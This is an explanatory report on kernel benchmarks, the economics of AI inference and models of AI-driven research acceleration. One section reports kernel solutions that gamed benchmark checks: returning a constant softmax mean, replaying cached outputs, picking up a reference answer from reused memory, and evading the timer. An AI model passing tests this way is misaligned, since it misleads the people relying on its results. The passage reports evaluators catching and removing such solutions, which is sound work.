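Company reports describe selected successes, while controlled tests give many models the same tasks and also count the failures. The best-known is KernelBench, a set of tasks from a Stanford laboratory in which a model must make code written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, run faster without changing its output.

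The evaluation group METR used a modified version of KernelBench in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks in the first three levels, left out a fourth level that requires reading large codebases, and added 14 harder tasks based on recent models such as DeepSeek-V3. Each task ran on a single H100.

METR's agent worked on eight attempts at a time. Whenever one finished, the agent chose an earlier version, favouring faster ones, and started a new attempt from it. Most models got 300 attempts per task. METR then took the fastest correct version, or the original if every attempt was slower, and calculated the geometric mean of the speedups.

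OpenAI's o3-mini made the code 1.81 times as fast on average. Choosing the best result from any model for each task raised the average to 2.01. The equivalent figure was 1.05 in the original KernelBench study, which spent less than a dollar per problem and used a much simpler set-up. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving the models more attempts and better tools.

The work was also cheap. METR estimates that optimising a task with o3-mini pays for itself if the user would otherwise run the code for more than 27 hours on an H100. Hiring a human kernel engineer, which may cost thousands of dollars per kernel, is worthwhile only for a much larger workload.

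But this is weak evidence about savings at a large provider, because the starting point was simple PyTorch code. METR estimates that leading laboratories spend around five engineer-years optimising inference for each model architecture. Its agents also failed to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints.

### How a kernel benchmark can mislead

Some KernelBench tasks could be passed without doing the intended computation. One kind required the mean of a softmax. Softmax outputs sum to 1, so the mean of 1,000 of them is always 0.001, and a kernel can return that number without reading the input. In other tasks, the output barely changed between tests, so a program could store an old answer and return it again. METR removed or changed such tasks.

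METR also removed a suspiciously fast solution. The program had apparently requested new memory and received the block where the reference program had just left the correct answer. METR discarded 17 more solutions because they spread work over several GPU queues, and the timer couldn't measure all of them reliably.

Rounding makes it harder to check whether a kernel is correct. Computers round floating-point numbers, so changing the order of a sum can change the result. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 still gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s first gives 2,050. A fast kernel usually reorders sums, so a test has to allow small differences in the output.

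Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* compares a kernel's outputs with the correct ones on random inputs, and it accepted differences of up to 0.01. If all the correct outputs are around 0.001, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. A provider also has to check the whole model's answers, because small errors can add up over many layers. OpenAI used Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan) to help check the kernels that Sol wrote.

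Many of the original tasks were also too small. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged them, which increased the running time of one simple operation from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. When a kernel runs for only 0.013 milliseconds, the time it takes to launch can hide any difference in how well it uses the GPU.

The baseline matters at least as much. *Auto-research with codex* describes how sankalp used OpenAI's agent in a 2026 programming contest on a matrix problem to write a kernel 232 times as fast as the organisers' baseline. The kernel came twelfth out of 183, so the speedup mostly reflects how slow the baseline was.

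### From the benchmark to a working server

A kernel that is faster in isolation can make a server slower. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that this happens routinely in vLLM and SGLang, because benchmarks use artificial inputs, one GPU and simplified interfaces. For example, a new kernel might be 20% faster on the input sizes in the benchmark but 10% slower on all others. If the benchmark's sizes account for 30% of the old kernel's running time on a live server, switching to the new kernel raises the total running time by about 3%.

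*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (July 2026) tested six leading coding agents on 30 operations and 440 input sizes taken from about 20 models in live services. These models run on a fleet of more than 10,000 accelerators that includes NVIDIA's H20. The study hid where each task came from so that agents couldn't look up the existing kernel. The best agent reached only 10.7% of the speed that the hardware should allow, and none matched the kernels already in use.

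In the same traces, five operations took about 64% of the GPU time. If OpenAI's service were similar and Sol improved only the five largest operations, it would have had to make them about 1.45 times as fast to achieve OpenAI's 20% cut in the total. That would be a large speedup for mature kernels, but a reasonable one for kernels written quickly for a new model.

Other results from 2026 are much better than 10.7%. In *CAKE* (2026), an agent and the compiler it uses improve together, and engineers can add a feature to the compiler when the agent needs it. The agent's kernel for a new type of attention ran 2.05 times as fast as the official one, FlashKDA, on average over six input sizes on a B200. The agent could time FlashKDA but not read its code. The agent also started from an existing matrix-multiplication kernel in FlashInfer, a library that serving systems use, and cut its running time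 by 18 to 23% over 35 input sizes.

The second gain is smaller, which makes sense because the FlashInfer kernel came from NVIDIA's own serving software and was probably better tuned than a kernel for a new design.

Agents can now also write the kind of kernel they failed at in METR's study. *Ask, Don't Equip* (November 2026) describes an agent called KernelSeek that wrote FlashAttention kernels for Hopper and Blackwell without NVIDIA's libraries. The Hopper version has about 3,600 lines and the Blackwell version about 10,200. Both use the same interface as vLLM's existing kernel, so an operator can swap one for the other and time them on identical inputs. When the fast code doesn't cover a case, the program uses a slow general kernel that still gives the right answer.

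Researchers have also started to connect kernel benchmarks to serving systems. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) collects real serving workloads and includes a function that puts the fastest validated kernel directly into a serving system. *LLM4LLM* (2026) measures a running model, searches for faster kernels for the parts that matter for speed, and accepts a change only if it helps in the deployed model. This made whole models faster on two kinds of GPU. But it works only for models running on a single GPU and doesn't yet handle continuous batching, and whoever runs the model has to repeat the measurements when prompts or batch sizes change.

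### Why agents still fail at most serving code

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents succeeded without human help between 1 August and 18 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing inference and serving code.

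This statement is about something different from July's claim that Sol "autonomously" rewrote production kernels, which is why the two seem to conflict even though the models had, if anything, improved since then.

The 25% counts only tasks that agents finished unaided. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the rest failures, but some may have succeeded after a person stepped in. Such help is common at OpenAI, whose earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People may have helped in the same way in July's "human-led process".

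Serving code also includes much more than kernels. A kernel has a clear specification, and a program can test its output and time it in seconds. A change to the scheduler may look fine until real traffic arrives, and it can improve throughput while making some users wait longer. Monitoring a training run is easier to automate than either, since the agent mostly has to notice that something has gone wrong.

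A low success rate matters much less when automatic tests can filter out the failures, because OpenAI needs to install only the version that works. If each attempt at a kernel succeeds 25% of the time and the attempts are independent, four attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success, and ten give 94%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the actual chances are lower.

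It also makes financial sense to make many attempts, even if most fail. Suppose a service spends $1 million a day on GPUs, and each attempt costs $5,000 for the agent and its experiments. If one attempt in four succeeds, each success costs $20,000 on average. A success that cuts serving cost by 1% saves $10,000 a day and pays for itself in two days. The return is lower if a person has to review every attempt, and The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop".

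The success rates are rough. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. The November report uses an updated method for comparing tasks of different lengths. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, so a 25% success rate could reflect more ability than a higher rate on easier tasks.

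None of these sources shows how much OpenAI's engineers would have saved without agents. The engineers would presumably have found some of the same improvements later. If they would have reached the full 20% three months after Sol did, automation saved 20% of the serving bill for three months, or about 5% of a year's bill. If they would never have had time to try, automation saves the full 20% for as long as OpenAI serves the model. Google's experience suggests the delay can be long, since AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

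## How does cheaper inference turn into more test-time compute?

When engineers or their agents make tokens cheaper to serve, customers can pay less for the same answer or spend the same money on more test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. The value of a saving therefore depends partly on how much the extra computation improves the answers and partly on how customers respond to lower prices.

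### Longer reasoning, more attempts and longer-running agents

A model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Doubling the length of a long answer more than doubles the provider's cost because of cache reads. On the H100 from the earlier examples, with 32 users and short prompts, a 10,000-token answer takes about 4.3 seconds of GPU time and a 20,000-token answer takes about 11.6 seconds, or 2.7 times as much. If better software halved the time of every operation, the model could write about 16,400 tokens in the original 4.3 seconds. Customers usually pay a flat rate per token, so if the provider halves its price, they get twice as many tokens for the same money.

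A system can also make several separate attempts and select one. Two attempts cost at most twice as much as one, because they can share the prompt's cache. They can also run at the same time.

An agent can keep working for hours, using tools and reacting to the results. The 30-step coding session described earlier costs $1.39 at Claude Opus 5's list prices. A 60-step session of the same kind costs $3.59, more than twice as much, because the agent resends a longer conversation at each step. If all prices halved, $1.39 would pay for about 50 steps.

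### Score against cost

On many benchmarks, each tenfold increase in inference compute adds a roughly constant number of points until the score nears its ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Hugh Zhang and Celia Chen for this pattern, and their own data give an idea of the slope. They fitted this regression:

logit(score) = a + b × time + p × log(cost of the run) + error

The coefficient p measures how much higher models from the same date score when a run costs more. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms, but base 10 fits its other results better than the natural logarithm, which is inconsistent with them. The table converts the estimates for the main sample into scores.

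| Benchmark | p | From 50%, with 2× the spending | From 50%, with 10× | From 90%, with 2× | From 90%, with 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.57 | 54% | 64% | 91% | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 0.73 | 55% | 67% | 92% | 95% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 1.5 | 61% | 82% | 93% | 98% |

The flattening near the top is partly due to the logit curve, which levels off at 100% whatever the data look like. The regression also compares different models, so a run may cost more because the model is bigger, not because it reasons for longer. A single model that reasons for longer could gain more or less than the regression's estimate.

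If each tenfold increase in spending adds a fixed number of points to a score, cutting the cost of inference by a factor of f adds log₁₀ f times that number at the same budget. On GPQA Diamond, a tenfold increase adds about 14 points to a score of 50%, so halving the cost adds about 4 points (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30). A year of serving improvements, which cuts the cost by a factor of 1.5 in the middle estimate, would add about 2.5 points. At that rate, serving work would take almost six years to make inference ten times cheaper.

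### Progress at a fixed price

Gundlach and colleagues used the same regression to estimate how fast scores improve when spending per run stays the same. On GPQA Diamond, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year without adjusting for cost and by 0.68 after adjusting for it. Starting from 50%, a score would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. About half of the measured progress on this benchmark was therefore associated with higher spending.

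Spending mattered less on the other benchmarks. The yearly rate fell from 1.10 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified and from 2.60 to 2.20 on AIME. A $0.10 model could match the AIME score that a $1 model had reached about three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers, improved maths and coding without directly raising inference costs.

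The GPQA Diamond result also depends on which models are included. Among the seven models that set records, the yearly rate is 1.00 with or without the adjustment. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, but their rising running costs prompted the question.

Better serving software is part of the progress at a fixed price, because a dollar buys more tokens. At 1.5-fold a year it would contribute about 0.10 of the 0.68, or 15%, if providers passed on the whole saving and customers spent it on more inference.

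### Why checkable tasks gain more from repeated attempts

If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

As with the agents' attempts at kernels, repetition helps only if someone can tell which attempt is right. A test suite can check a program and a proof checker can check a proof, but there is no comparable test for a business plan. For questions with short answers, the system can at least choose the most common answer.

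Suppose a model attempts a benchmark of 100 problems. On each attempt, it has a 50% chance of solving any of the first 40 problems, a 5% chance of solving any of the next 30, and no chance of solving the last 30. Its wrong answers vary on the first group, but on each problem in the second it gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

| Attempts per problem | Score with a perfect checker | Score with a vote |
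|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| 10 | 52% | about 40% |
| 100 | 70% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% |

The score from voting levels off early because voting can only select the answer the model gives most often. A checker can identify a correct answer even when the model rarely produces one, so the score keeps rising with more attempts until only the problems the model cannot solve remain. With a budget for ten attempts, halving the price raises the score with a checker from 52% to 59% and hardly changes the score with voting. With a budget for 100 attempts, halving the price adds almost nothing to either score.

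A flawed checker can spoil this advantage. If a model is right once in 100 attempts and the checker lets through 1% of wrong answers, about half of the answers that pass are wrong. Some of the kernel tasks that METR removed had this problem.

### What the November figures show

Cheaper tokens lead to more test-time compute only if customers buy more of them. EconoTimes reports that paid token use rose 79% between October and November 2026 while the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%.

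The article names no source, but its figures probably come from JPMorgan. 华尔街见闻's *AI需求分化* (2026) describes the September edition of a JPMorgan tracker that follows the same unusual combination of data: token use and average prices on the marketplace OpenRouter, rental prices for three NVIDIA chips outside the largest cloud companies, and spot prices for the same two memory chips. If so, the November figures for token use and prices cover only one marketplace. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's paid-use data exclude subscriptions, direct purchases from AI companies, free models and customers who use their own access keys.

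The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. For large changes it is better to use logarithms, and the November figures then give

ln 1.79 ÷ −ln 0.61 = 0.582 ÷ 0.494 ≈ 1.2

OpenRouter's own measure was also 1.2 for the fourth quarter up to 16 November, after 5.5 in the second quarter and 1.6 in the third. A demand curve is unlikely to change that much in half a year, which is one sign that these numbers don't isolate the effect of price.

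Token use was also growing for other reasons, such as new models and the spread of agents. If token use would have risen 30% in November at unchanged prices, the fall in price accounts for only a further 38%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.65.

The average price can also fall without any customer seeing a lower price. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded list prices daily and found that 83% of the 374 paid models kept the same price all month. The rest had 129 cuts and 123 increases between them. If customers buy 100 tokens at $1 each, and a new project then uses 79 tokens at 10 cents each, total use rises 79%, spending rises 8% and the average price falls 40%. These changes nearly match November's, even though no price in the example changes.

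Something similar seems to have happened on OpenRouter. In the last full week of November, total use rose from 210 to 252 trillion tokens (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*). Use of one cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, grew by about 35 trillion tokens, more than four-fifths of the net increase.

### Better estimates of the response to price

A discount on only some models is closer to an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares three OpenAI models released on the company's marketplace on the same day in July 2026. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter sold two of them, Terra and Luna, at half price, while the third, Sol, stayed at its list price. OpenAI also cut its own prices for Terra and Luna during this period, so for most of it Terra cost 60% less than at launch and Luna 90% less.

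Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra, 13.8-fold for Luna and 1.1-fold for Sol. With Sol as the control, the elasticities are about 1.8 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. But about three-quarters of the market share the two models gained came from OpenAI's competitors. Much of the increase was therefore switching between providers, and the elasticity for AI as a whole must be considerably lower.

Growth can easily hide the effect of price on use. In the six days after the half-price offer ended, average daily use of Terra and Luna was 38% higher than during the offer, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that customers buy more when prices go up.

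Demirer and colleagues compared prices across companies that host the same open model, so that differences in model quality could not affect the result. Across 32,539 daily observations, they found a price elasticity of demand of 1.11. This estimate includes customers who only switched hosts, and OpenRouter's software makes some of those switches automatically. They therefore conclude that the short-run elasticity for the whole market is well below 1.11. The market-wide elasticity could be higher over several years, because companies need time to find new uses for AI.

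### The Jevons argument

In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase the total amount burned. Optimists about AI spending make the same argument about tokens, and data from most of 2026 seemed to support them. Between the first full week of January and mid-November, the average price per token on OpenRouter fell 83%, but customers used 44 times as many tokens and spent 7.6 times as much.

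In the last four weeks of that period, however, token use rose 39% from the preceding four weeks while spending did not grow. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Phillips that the businesses that use AI the most are also slowing their spending the most. He said they can now get a lot of work done with a fairly cheap model.

One weak month on OpenRouter proves little, though. If the November figures do come from JPMorgan's tracker, spending grew 7% a month in July and August, 28% in September, 40% in October and 8% in November. Growth could have returned to its summer pace after two exceptional months.

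Even when spending stays flat, GPU use can rise, depending on why the price fell. With an elasticity of 1.2, halving the price raises token use 2.3-fold. GPU use then rises only 15% if the price fell because software doubled each GPU's output, but 2.3-fold if the seller accepted a thinner margin.

GPU rental prices rose in November, by 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the B200, so demand for computing was probably still growing faster than supply. But that demand grew more slowly than the token count, because many of the new tokens came from small models that need little hardware.

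### Who keeps the saving

If the true elasticity is 0.65, halving the price raises token use 1.6-fold and lowers the customer's bill by 22%. A customer who always spends a fixed budget has an elasticity of 1, so the whole price cut goes to extra tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber used up its AI budget in the first four months of the year and later capped monthly spending at $1,500 per employee. An employee who regularly reaches that cap will spend any price cut on more use. OpenRouter's study found that large enterprises tend to keep the savings while growing companies built around AI expand their use, according to a short summary in 中财网's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026).

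As inference got cheaper in 2025, customers mostly moved to better models instead of paying less per token. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens, before caching discounts. Over the same year, the intelligence score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Few customers bought the best model available. The 90th-percentile token came from a model that scored about 0.6, while the best model scored over 0.7. In 2026, customers moved much of their work to cheap models, and the average price fell.

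Some of the gain reaches users as speed. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that a single agent on a GB300 rack received 848 tokens a second, up from 596 about a month earlier. At those rates, an hour of uninterrupted generation produces 3.1 million tokens instead of 2.1 million. The test doesn't measure the rack's total output, so it doesn't show whether the tokens also became cheaper. In July, OpenAI's Fast mode also offered Sol's customers speed instead of a lower price.

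No public data divide the growth in tokens between longer answers, repeated attempts and new tasks, so the share of the saving that goes into longer reasoning is unknown. Total token counts are a poor substitute for that breakdown because they include input. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, only 0.3% of tokens were output, so most of a 44-fold increase in total tokens could come from agents rereading their own conversations.

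## How does cheaper inference turn into more copies of AI researchers?

An AI company can also use serving gains for its own research. If each GPU generates more tokens, the company can run more agents at once, and some of them can work on better models, kernels and serving systems. Whether this feedback loop could sustain itself depends on how much research the extra agents add.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

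Parallel copies are instances of the same model working at the same time on different tasks. The number a company can run is

copies = GPUs × throughput per GPU ÷ tokens per second per agent

where throughput counts only output tokens. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use an equivalent formula: algorithmic efficiency times the computing power available for inference, divided by what one copy needs.

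Throughput falls as each agent runs faster, because faster service means smaller batches. Suppose a company runs the 30-billion-weight model from the earlier examples on 1,000 B200s, with 8-bit weights. Each agent has a 50,000-token conversation, so its cache takes up 5 GB. If memory reading is the only limit and each agent runs at 50 tokens a second, a step can take 20 milliseconds. A B200 can read 160 GB in that time, enough for the weights and 26 caches. At 200 tokens a second, it can read only 40 GB per step, enough for the weights and two caches.

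| Tokens per second per agent | Output tokens per second per GPU | Agents on 1,000 GPUs | Time for one agent to write a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,300 | 26,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 1.4 hours |

The slow agents write more than three times as many tokens in total, so they are better for work that splits into independent pieces, such as testing thousands of kernel variants. But extra copies can't speed up work in which each step depends on the last. A project that needs ten million tokens in sequence takes 56 hours at the lower speed and 14 at the higher one.

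The formula counts agents that are generating text, but real agents also wait for tests and experiments to finish. If they wait half the time and the serving system can move their caches off the GPU, the same hardware can support about twice as many agents.

Better software can increase either the number of copies or their speed. The savings OpenAI disclosed for GPT-5.6 imply that the same hardware can generate up to 44% more tokens, which would allow up to 44% more copies at the same speed.

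### How many agents OpenAI uses

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 hours of agent work for every hour of human work. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people had worked.

Spending has grown even faster. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. The company's November report, *Research acceleration*, puts the median at $2,400 a day, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000. The median rose about fourfold in two or three months. Emberson finds a similar pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

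At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher. OpenAI spends less than that to serve the tokens. If serving them costs 40% of the list price, for example, the daily cost is $960. However, a company that is short of GPUs also gives up the revenue it could have earned by selling those tokens.

These figures measure how much the agents run, which is a poor guide to how much research they do. An agent can spend eight hours on an experiment that nobody uses, so 3.1 agent-workdays are not equivalent to 3.1 extra researchers. Udinmwen reports that agents finish 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI found that very little of the text its agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the computing power available to researchers had also grown significantly.

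### Why progress grows more slowly than the number of copies

Some of the extra effort is duplicated work. Two teams may test the same idea, or one may finish something that the other's result has made unnecessary. Economists often represent this by assuming that

research progress ∝ effort^λ

where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, progress grows with the square root of effort, so 44% more effort brings only 20% more progress. Copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people do, since they tend to have similar ideas.

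The 44% increase also applies only to the agents' share of the effort. If an agent-workday at OpenAI were worth as much as a human one, total effort per human workday would rise from 4.1 workdays to about 5.5, and progress would rise by 15%. If it were worth a tenth as much, effort would rise by 10% and progress by 5%.

Tasks that only people can do are a further limit. Tadepalli treats research as a set of tasks that can't fully replace one another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can: at 0 the tasks are needed in fixed proportions, and above 1 more of one can largely make up for a lack of another. With an elasticity of 0.5, slightly below Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the formula for research capacity is fairly simple:

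research capacity = 1 ÷ (α² ÷ X + (1 − α)² ÷ L)

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, X is the amount of AI labour and L is the amount of human labour. If AI labour is scarce enough that people also work on the tasks AI can do, capacity is X + L. The table shows capacity relative to people working alone, before any loss from duplication.

| AI labour relative to human labour | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
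|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 10× | 3.6× | 11× |
| 100× | 4.0× | 55× |
| Unlimited | 4.0× | 100× |

When AI can do only half the tasks, agents soon have to wait for people. If a company starts with ten times as much AI labour as human labour, 44% more copies add 3% to its research capacity in the middle column and 37% in the last one. The same improvement in serving software is therefore worth much more to a company that has automated most of its research.

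Experiments also compete with agents for GPUs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where research compute is the computing power for testing ideas. With the same experiments, 44% more labour raises progress by 22%. A company could instead keep the same number of agents and give the GPUs they no longer need to experiments. If agents do all the labour and start with 55% of the GPUs, which is the best split under this formula, that would raise progress by only 15%.

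OpenAI's researchers seem to have many competing uses for GPUs. In August, new security restrictions cut the GPUs allocated to experiments on the company's Astra models by 59% in a week, and researchers offset about 85% of the drop by allocating more GPUs to other models.

Better serving software can ease the shortage slightly, because some experiments involve running inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many attempts at each problem, so faster decoding makes the experiment cheaper.

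### Tadepalli's two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

In October 2026, Tadepalli used the task model to work out when AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. New ideas get harder to find, so AI progress has to increase research capacity fast enough to make up for this. Tadepalli separates two ways it can do so:

- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
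- **Efficiency** is how much work AI gets done per unit of computing power on those tasks. A better answer at the same cost counts as an efficiency gain.

Cheaper inference raises efficiency, but self-sustaining acceleration needs gains in both efficiency and capability. If capability doesn't improve fast enough, people hold back progress, as in the table's middle column. If capability improves without efficiency, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks and can't keep up with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

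Tadepalli measures each by its returns, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Returns above 1 mean that a doubling of effort brings more than enough improvement to pay for the next doubling. For efficiency, the calculation uses yearly growth rates on a logarithmic scale:

efficiency returns = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The numerator corresponds to AI becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the denominator to research staff growing about 2.4-fold.

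The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the distribution of working hours across METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work that only people could do. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more training compute. He leaves out the compute share because the question is what happens when computing power is fixed. The result is a return of 3.45, measured on the limit that human-only tasks put on research capacity, as in the last row of the table above.

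Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions | | | 49% |

Tadepalli points out that the 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it isn't a forecast. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

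That rate is an average of four very different estimates:

| Estimate | Yearly rate, log scale | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score, after removing hardware gains | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Computation to train a language model to a fixed level | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Computation to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Training improvements that help equally at any model size | 0.09 | 1/6 |

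Only the price estimate, the threefold yearly gain found by Gundlach and colleagues, concerns inference. Using it alone would raise the efficiency returns to 1.36, while using the lowest estimate alone would give 0.10. The central result is so close to the threshold of 1 that the choice of weights largely determines whether it falls above or below.

The data also cover different periods, since the prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 while the staff figures go back to late 2022. The model leaves out fully automated research and the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. It treats AI with better research judgement than any person as only an efficiency gain on one task.

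### Full automation against limited experiments

Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic about acceleration. According to Tadepalli, they assume that AI has already automated all AI research, so no human-only tasks remain to slow it down. They estimate the returns to software research at between 1 and 4, so the whole range is at or above the threshold of 1. Other central estimates that Tadepalli collects range from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models.

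*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines AI labour as computing power times efficiency, and derives a "labour explosion" in which more efficient AI supplies more researchers, who make AI more efficient still. The paper calls this something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. But this holds only if the extra labour can do all the necessary work, and in Tadepalli's model, efficiency gains alone eventually stall.

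Even full automation might not be enough if experiments are the limit. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily labour can replace research compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages, and got opposite answers from two versions of the model:

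| What research needs besides labour | Elasticity of substitution | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Any computing power | 2.58 | more labour can replace compute |
| Experiments near the size of the best models | −0.10 | labour and experiments are needed in fixed proportions |

The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, doubling the number of agents without running more large experiments adds nothing to progress. Making algorithms more efficient doesn't help either, because it lowers training costs by the same factor for the experiments and the models they have to match.

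The evidence for this pessimistic version is weak. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute at each company, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, even though they wanted to measure that number's effect. It also puts training compute on both sides of their regression, which probably accounts for much of its close fit. The optimistic version has better data but doesn't account for how testing an idea for a larger model can require a larger experiment.

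Much depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a run a thousandth of the size gives a reliable answer, a company can do a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu show that this doesn't remove the bottleneck if the ratio between small and full-size runs stays fixed. But agents that steadily improved at designing small experiments could keep easing the bottleneck.

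### What the acceleration at Anthropic suggests

The best recent evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

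Tadepalli disputes the 80% because, if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to give them more compute for experiments too. Accounting for that increase lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This supports a middle position in the debate over experiments, that more AI labour speeds up research but a company gets the full benefit only if it also expands its research compute.

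Estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress differ widely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that every researcher would have to work about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which Redwood Research takes to mean a speedup of about 40 times. Both figures are for faster work, and running five times as many slow agents would probably achieve less because they would duplicate work.

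Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. But one doubling of the pace doesn't show that the next will be as easy, and Tadepalli tries to use returns to answer whether it will be.

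### What serving and kernel gains could add

Serving gains are only part of the efficiency progress in Tadepalli's model. Dividing this reference's low, middle and high estimates of the yearly gain by the same growth in research staff gives the returns from serving work alone:

| Yearly serving gain | Log scale | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 1.5× | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 2.0× | 0.69 | 0.81 |

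Even the high estimate is below 1, so serving and kernel work could not sustain an acceleration without better models. But it could still bring the combined returns above 1. Removing a 1.5-fold serving gain from the price estimate would lower Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.83.

The three training estimates exclude serving gains, but they probably overstate how much cheaper a better model is to run. For language models, the estimate is that training computation falls 2.7-fold a year, but the matching drop in model size makes each token only about 1.6 times cheaper. Multiplying that by a 1.5-fold serving gain gives a total of about 2.5-fold a year, which happens to match Tadepalli's average.

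Kernel work also depends less on large experiments than most AI research does. Testing a kernel can take just one GPU, while testing a new training method may take thousands. So if experiments become the bottleneck, agents could still keep improving kernels and serving software. If research were 20% faster, a year's worth of serving improvements would take ten months.

But hardware limits how far those improvements can go, and Tadepalli's model does not include that limit. If a company's serving system runs a given model at a third of the speed its chips allow, engineers can make it at most three times as fast. Under the square-root assumption, three times as many copies would give a one-time 1.7-fold speedup in research. A new chip or model design can give engineers more room for improvement, as Blackwell did, but the company has to wait for the chip or find the better design.
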